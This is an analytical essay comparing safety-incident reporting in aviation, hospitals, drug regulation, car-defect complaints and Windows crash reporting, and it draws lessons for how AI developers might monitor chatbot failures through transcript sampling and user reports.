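Airliners record their speed, height, control positions, engine settings and other data throughout each flight. In flight-data monitoring, an airline copies these records after landing and uses software to find anything outside set limits, such as an approach flown too fast or an unusually hard touchdown. Because the airline knows how many flights it monitored, it can calculate how often each event happens at each airport.

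Recorders also measure physical events more accurately than people remember them. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft fell in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance.

Flight recorders show little about why a crew acted as it did. If the software finds that approaches to one runway are too fast three times as often as approaches to others, the crews might be careless, or controllers might be keeping aircraft high to avoid other traffic and then asking them to descend late. To find out, many airlines let a trusted go-between, often a union pilot, identify and phone the crew without giving their names to managers. The call may be unnecessary if the crew has already filed a report. Similarly, air traffic computers showed the altitude deviations mentioned earlier, and pilots explained the causes in their reports to ASRS.

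Controllers see different problems from pilots. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how reporting rose after controllers got their own non-punitive scheme, which sends copies of its reports to ASRS. Between 2001 and 2011, controllers never sent more than 1,689 reports a year directly to ASRS. In 2010 the new scheme supplied 8,474, an increase surely too large for more mistakes alone to explain.

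ASRS analysts match these accounts with pilots' reports of the same events. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told Rosenkrans that the combination lets analysts ask why something happened, and that people who work from a single source risk settling on a cause in isolation.

In 2011, controllers' reports led ASRS to issue urgent alerts on 23 safety issues. The issues included similar-sounding names for points on departure routes, radar data missing from a display, and pilots often reading back their departure instructions incorrectly. If a controller hears and corrects such a mistake, the aircraft flies the right route and its recorder contains nothing unusual. Controllers also reported faults in new air traffic software soon after it came into use, which one ASRS manager compared to quality assurance.

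These examples show that controllers reported hazards that checking flight data against speed and height limits would not have revealed. The examples come from people who run the reporting system, and they don't establish how much airlines would have learned from flight data alone.

### Four reports out of 393 injuries

Hospital reporting looks much worse when researchers judge it by how many injuries it finds. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on the same 795 patients, chosen at random from October 2004 admissions to three leading US hospitals. It counted physical injuries from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that caused death.

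The first method was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, and the second was software that searched the diagnosis codes assigned when patients left hospital. In the third, trained reviewers read each patient's records for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine, or an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether the patient had been injured, and physicians made the final judgement.

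| Method | Injuries found | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 90.1% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 8.9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% |

At one hospital, a separate team examined everything on file about the same patients, which allowed Classen and colleagues to estimate the share of injured patients each method identified. Record review identified 94.9 percent, the code search 5.8 percent and voluntary reports none. A search with a much longer list of codes identified 46.6 percent, but it also wrongly flagged about a tenth of the uninjured patients.

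Voluntary reporting did not reliably catch the more serious injuries either. Eight of the 393 injuries ended in death. Record review found four of these, the code search found the other four, and voluntary reports included none.

The three methods' counts add up to exactly 393, so apparently no injury appears under more than one method. That would be surprising given the record review's high sensitivity, and the researchers may have credited each injury to a single method. If so, the table understates what the other two methods could find. The institute that developed the record-review tool partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. But another study supports the finding about voluntary reports. Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, found that staff had reported only 6 percent of the injuries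 that the same kind of review revealed.

Reports added almost nothing to the count, even at hospitals that had won recognition for their safety work. The comparison could not show whether reports helped in other ways, because its definition of harm excluded near misses and the researchers did not compare how well each method explained an injury. For example, a chart may record that a nurse gave an antidote at 3 am but not that two drugs came in nearly identical vials. The result fits Macrae's advice to count common harms in some other way and reserve reporting systems for unusual events.

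People read the records in the successful record review, so its success does not show that automation works. The automated method used only discharge codes and did badly. Software that reads the full notes might do far better, and Classen and colleagues mention a health system that had already automated the review tool.

### Drug reports and insurance claims

Doctors and patients also leave most side effects unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. A median of 94 percent went unreported. In general practice, the median fell from 95 percent for all reactions to 80 percent for the more serious ones, but in hospital studies it stayed at 95 percent even for serious reactions.

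A regulator cannot correct for underreporting by multiplying every count by the same number, because the rate of underreporting varies. In the middle half of the studies, 82 to 98 percent of reactions went unreported. One hundred reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 real reactions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now has a second source that avoids this problem. Its Sentinel system analyses health insurance claims, which list the medicines people collected and the conditions doctors treated them for. According to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the system was receiving new data on about 129 million currently insured people in April 2024. The patient records stay with the insurers, which each run the same analysis program sent by the centre and return only summary results.

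Insurance claims show how many people took a drug and how many of them were later treated for a particular condition, so the FDA can calculate rates and compare them with rates among similar patients. But claims contain few clinical details and omit reactions that nobody treated.

The FDA usually starts with reports and then investigates further with Sentinel. For example, it found a published account of one infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a birthmark-like growth. It then used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them, and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The FDA also looked at poison-centre data, other published cases and its database of reported side effects, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). It eventually added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers about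 the risk to children and other patients who can't describe their symptoms.

Sentinel can also show that an alarm was probably false. A register of pregnancies suggested that babies exposed to the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil had more heart defects than expected, but it included few women. Sentinel's analyses found no association with heart defects, and a later analysis found no association with other malformations. FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence* lists another Sentinel study, prompted by reports of inflamed small blood vessels in people taking newer blood thinners.

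Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 possible safety problems that had emerged after a drug's approval. In that period, Sentinel's work contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 studies it helped the FDA conclude that no action was needed. Sentinel also helped the FDA remove restrictions on alosetron, a drug for severe irritable bowel syndrome that had a special safety programme because it can cut off blood flow to the bowel. After the FDA relaxed the programme, Sentinel found that the complication was occurring at about the rate given on the label. The agency then ended the programme, a decision for which a fall in voluntary reports would have been poor evidence.

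The FDA has also tried to use Sentinel to find new problems. Its TreeScan software searches for unexpectedly frequent diagnoses among people who have started a drug, without anyone naming a suspected side effect beforehand. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, it flagged nausea and diarrhoea, which are known side effects, and obesity, which is a common reason for taking the drug. By September 2025, the scans had mostly confirmed what clinical trials had already shown, and the FDA had formally investigated alerts from two TreeScan analyses and closed both investigations at a preliminary stage.

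This is somewhat reassuring about the drugs, but it is weak evidence that scans cannot discover anything. The FDA had run only a few scans, on widely used drugs. The three pilot scans did not look for cancer or problems in pregnancy, and they covered only drugs with at least 25,000 new users.

Reports have prompted far more regulatory action than Sentinel has. From 2008 to 2019, the FDA published 603 possible safety problems identified from FAERS. By December 2021 it had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78 percent) had led to action, almost always a change to the drug's label. These counts leave little doubt that most suspicions begin with reports. They can't be compared directly with Sentinel's, though, because they cover different years and Sentinel mostly tests suspicions that began elsewhere.

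FDAnews' *Most Safety-Inspired Labeling Changes Aren't Supported by Published Studies, Study Finds* reports that Yale researchers found support in published studies for less than a third of the safety labeling changes they examined, and corroboration from the FDA's Sentinel system for none. The FDA may not have run a Sentinel analysis in most of those cases. Even so, it often changed labels based on case reports, and nobody knows how many of those changes a good study would have overturned.

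### Car complaints and the ignition switch

The US car-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received detailed accounts of a defect in General Motors (GM) cars for more than a decade without recognising it. From February 2014, GM recalled 8.7 million US vehicles because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the power steering, power brakes and airbags lost power. The defect has been linked to more than 110 deaths.

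The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) examined how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had missed a vehicle safety defect. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints from the public in 2014, or about 330 per working day, which is close to the daily intake at the Aviation Safety Reporting System. One employee screened them all. He spent about half his day on other duties, which would leave less than 45 seconds per complaint, and he typically decided within seconds whether one needed a closer look. He passed about 10 percent to eight colleagues and set the rest aside.

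The complaints were often hard to use. The screener estimated that 50 to 75 percent named the wrong part of the car, and that about a quarter contained too little information to tell whether there was a safety problem. Four of the eight colleagues did not consistently search for similar complaints, in some cases because it took too long.

Some drivers had nevertheless described the fault precisely. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour on a freeway. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In June 2005, a Chevrolet Cobalt owner sent in a letter calling the fault "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and explaining that a service manager had reproduced it by knocking a gadget on her key ring with his knee.

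NHTSA also had automated data from a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin. The car's event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of information around a collision, showed that the ignition had been in the "accessory" position, but not how it got there. A state trooper searched NHTSA's own website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off during driving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. In a February 2007 report, the trooper concluded that the key had probably turned in the same way and prevented the airbags from inflating.

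Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file that year, but neither made the connection. One noted the switch position but blamed the long delay between the car's first and final impacts. In November 2007, NHTSA considered a proposal to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, which cited four deaths, and turned it down. An investigator had compared the rate of airbag complaints with the rates for similar cars and found nothing unusual. When a colleague suggested reopening the matter in 2010, the investigator found the rate was falling, and they dropped it again.

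Counting airbag complaints was therefore misleading, but reading one of the reports closely would have revealed the cause. The count also depended on drivers and contractors choosing the right category, and a driver whose engine stalled without a crash had no reason to mention airbags.

Automation also failed in a more ordinary way. Manufacturers must send NHTSA certain technical reports, and the agency used a text filter to choose which ones its staff should read. In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents in the newer Microsoft Word format, which the filter could not open. Between then and late 2013, NHTSA received 13 reports on airbags in Cobalts that may have been related to the defect, and its staff reviewed one. They did not notice the problem with the filter until after the recall. As with Anthropic's missed batch of transcripts, making the filter more accurate would not have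 helped with documents it never processed.

Several people read the crucial evidence, though more readers might still have helped. The agency's staff later acknowledged that they had not understood when the airbags were supposed to inflate, and three screeners assigned to airbag cases had no training in airbags. Language models could now connect the knee in the 2003 complaint with the key ring in the 2005 letter and the trooper's report, probably within minutes. Someone at the agency would still have had to accept that explanation and open an investigation. In 2013, the office declined 32 of 56 proposals to investigate cars and other light vehicles, and recorded no justification for 18 of those refusals.

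### A billion computers reporting crashes

Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting is the closest precedent in scale for an AI developer. By 2009, about a billion computers ran software that could report crashes, and the service could process more than 100 million reports a day. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) explains how a limited number of programmers could use these reports.

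The system depends on the difference between an error, which is a single failure on one computer, and a bug, which is the mistake in the code that causes it. One bug may cause a million errors, so Microsoft sorts errors into groups called buckets and tries to have exactly one bucket for each bug.

Sorting of crash reports begins on the user's computer. When a program crashes, Windows builds a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the exact position in that component's code where the program stopped. If the same version of a program crashes at the same point on two computers, both produce the same label. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft.

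For more than 90 percent of reports, Microsoft needs only the label, because it already has enough information about that bucket. Otherwise, it requests a "minidump", a small extract from the computer's memory at the time of the crash. By default it tries to collect only three minidumps per bucket every 30 days. Programmers who need more can request other data, such as particular settings or log files, which Microsoft collects from the next computers to hit the same error. This is similar to the ASRS analyst's telephone call, except that the analyst calls the person who sent the original report.

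Microsoft's servers then examine the memory extract and may move the report to a different bucket. The error often lies outside the instruction that crashed, because another part of the program may have passed it bad data. The analysis software therefore works backwards through the chain of functions that led to the crash and ranks each by how likely it is to be the cause. A basic function for copying memory ranks lowest because it is known never to be the cause. By 2009 the software contained about 500 rules of this kind, and programmers were adding roughly one a week.

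### Grouping mistakes and silent faults

The method often splits one bug across several buckets. Glerum and colleagues checked this on a test version of Microsoft Office 2010. For PowerPoint, programmers found that 30.6 percent of reports were outside their bug's main bucket. Another 6.2 percent were alone in their buckets, and the researchers assumed that these were misfiled as well. The total was about 37 percent for PowerPoint, compared with 18 percent for Outlook, the lowest of the programs. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits.

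Less often, two different bugs end up in the same bucket. Microsoft can tolerate this because once programmers fix the more common bug, reports of the other keep arriving and become easier to see. Waiting for this is acceptable when a crash loses somebody ten minutes' work, but not when a few complaints about lethal doses are grouped with many about a chatbot's tone.

Programmers usually start with the largest buckets. In the Office test, a quarter of all reports fell into fewer than 0.3 percent of the buckets, so a few repairs could help many users. Programmers could also compare many reports to find causes that no single report would reveal. One set of crashes seemed to come from a part of Windows, until programmers noticed that 96 percent of the affected computers had the same device driver from an outside company, far more than its market share would predict. The company then found the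 bug in its code.

Microsoft also received bug reports written by people, but across seven products its programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug that came from an automatic report. Glerum and colleagues say this is because an automatic report records the program's internal state, while a person can describe only the symptoms. Programmers may favour bugs that are easy to diagnose, so their decisions about what to fix are an imperfect measure of a report's value. Still, this result is the strongest evidence from any of these fields that good automated data can make human accounts less useful.

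The comparison is fairest for crashes, because Windows creates a report when a program crashes, stops responding for five seconds, fails to install, or meets another condition that a programmer has specified. If a spreadsheet program added a column incorrectly and displayed a believable total, Windows would send no report, and Microsoft would have to rely on an accountant noticing that the figures didn't balance.

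Programmers can detect some silent faults if they know what the correct result should be. Windows sets unused memory to zeros, and since Vista it has regularly checked a sample of that memory before using it again. If any zero has changed to a one, it files an error report. These reports exposed faulty hardware that had been corrupting memory without causing an immediate crash. A check that compares a chatbot's timetable with the original medication chart would work on the same principle.

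Even a fully automatic system has uneven reporting. Microsoft needed users' permission to collect error reports, and it estimated that it received 40 to 50 percent of errors from Windows XP but 70 to 80 percent from Vista, where people could agree once to all future reports. During one malware outbreak, a single computer sent 27,000 reports.

### Which findings carry over to AI

Voluntary reports should be just as poor a measure of how often problems occur with AI systems as they are in medicine. Nurses and doctors have professional training and some duty to report, but they left out more than 90 percent of injuries and side effects. Chatbot users have neither, so a developer that wants to know how common a problem is should sample its transcripts.

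In drug safety, a person's report usually raises a suspicion and automated data then tests it. That sequence should work for AI too. An AI developer could do this much faster than the FDA, because it has the transcript behind the report and can search for similar ones the same day. Sentinel's arrangement with insurers is also worth copying. A regulator could send one classifier to several AI developers, who would run it on their own logs and return only the counts. The regulator could then compare companies without them handing over any conversations, though someone would have to check that each company had run the classifier on all of its traffic.

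TreeScan's poor record is a less reliable guide to how well scans of transcripts will work, because an insurance claim reduces a doctor's visit to a few codes, while a transcript contains everything the user and the chatbot wrote. Scans of transcripts should therefore discover more, as Clio did when it found the spam network.

But a chatbot's log usually ends before anyone is hurt, while hospital and insurance records also contain evidence of the harm. A patient who receives the wrong medicine usually stays in the hospital, so the antidote, the abnormal test and the extra days in bed all go into the same chart. Insurers likewise record the treatment that follows a bad reaction, and Windows makes its report at the moment of the crash. A search of transcripts would therefore miss many of the injuries that a review of hospital records would catch. For harm that happens after the conversation,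 reports are probably more useful to an AI developer than they were to Classen and colleagues.

Microsoft's method of grouping does not transfer directly to AI systems. A crash happens at an identifiable place in the code, which produces the same label on every computer. A wrong dose in a model's answer has no such location in the code, and the model may answer the same request correctly for one user and wrongly for the next. Developers have to group AI failures by meaning, and language models are much better suited to this than fixed rules. Developers should also be slower than Microsoft to dismiss a report that matches no other. Glerum and colleagues assumed, from ten years' experience with very large samples, that real bugs always recur. With voluntary reports, an unmatched report may be the only one anybody ever sends about a serious problem, as the L-1011 report nearly was.

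Repairs are also harder to confirm in a model than in ordinary software. If programmers correct the faulty line of code, the crash stops and its bucket stops growing. But retraining a model may make wrong doses rarer without eliminating them, or make them more common in another language. A developer would need to keep sampling after the fix, and keep accepting reports in case the problem returned in a form the sample missed.

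Car owners resemble chatbot users more than the other reporters in these fields do, since both are untrained and often wrong about which part has failed. An AI developer can avoid much of NHTSA's trouble by attaching the transcript to each complaint and having a model read every one, so that nobody has to judge 330 complaints a day in a few seconds each. The developer could still repeat NHTSA's mistake from 2007, when staff had both the recorder data and the trooper's explanation but did not know enough about airbags to connect them.
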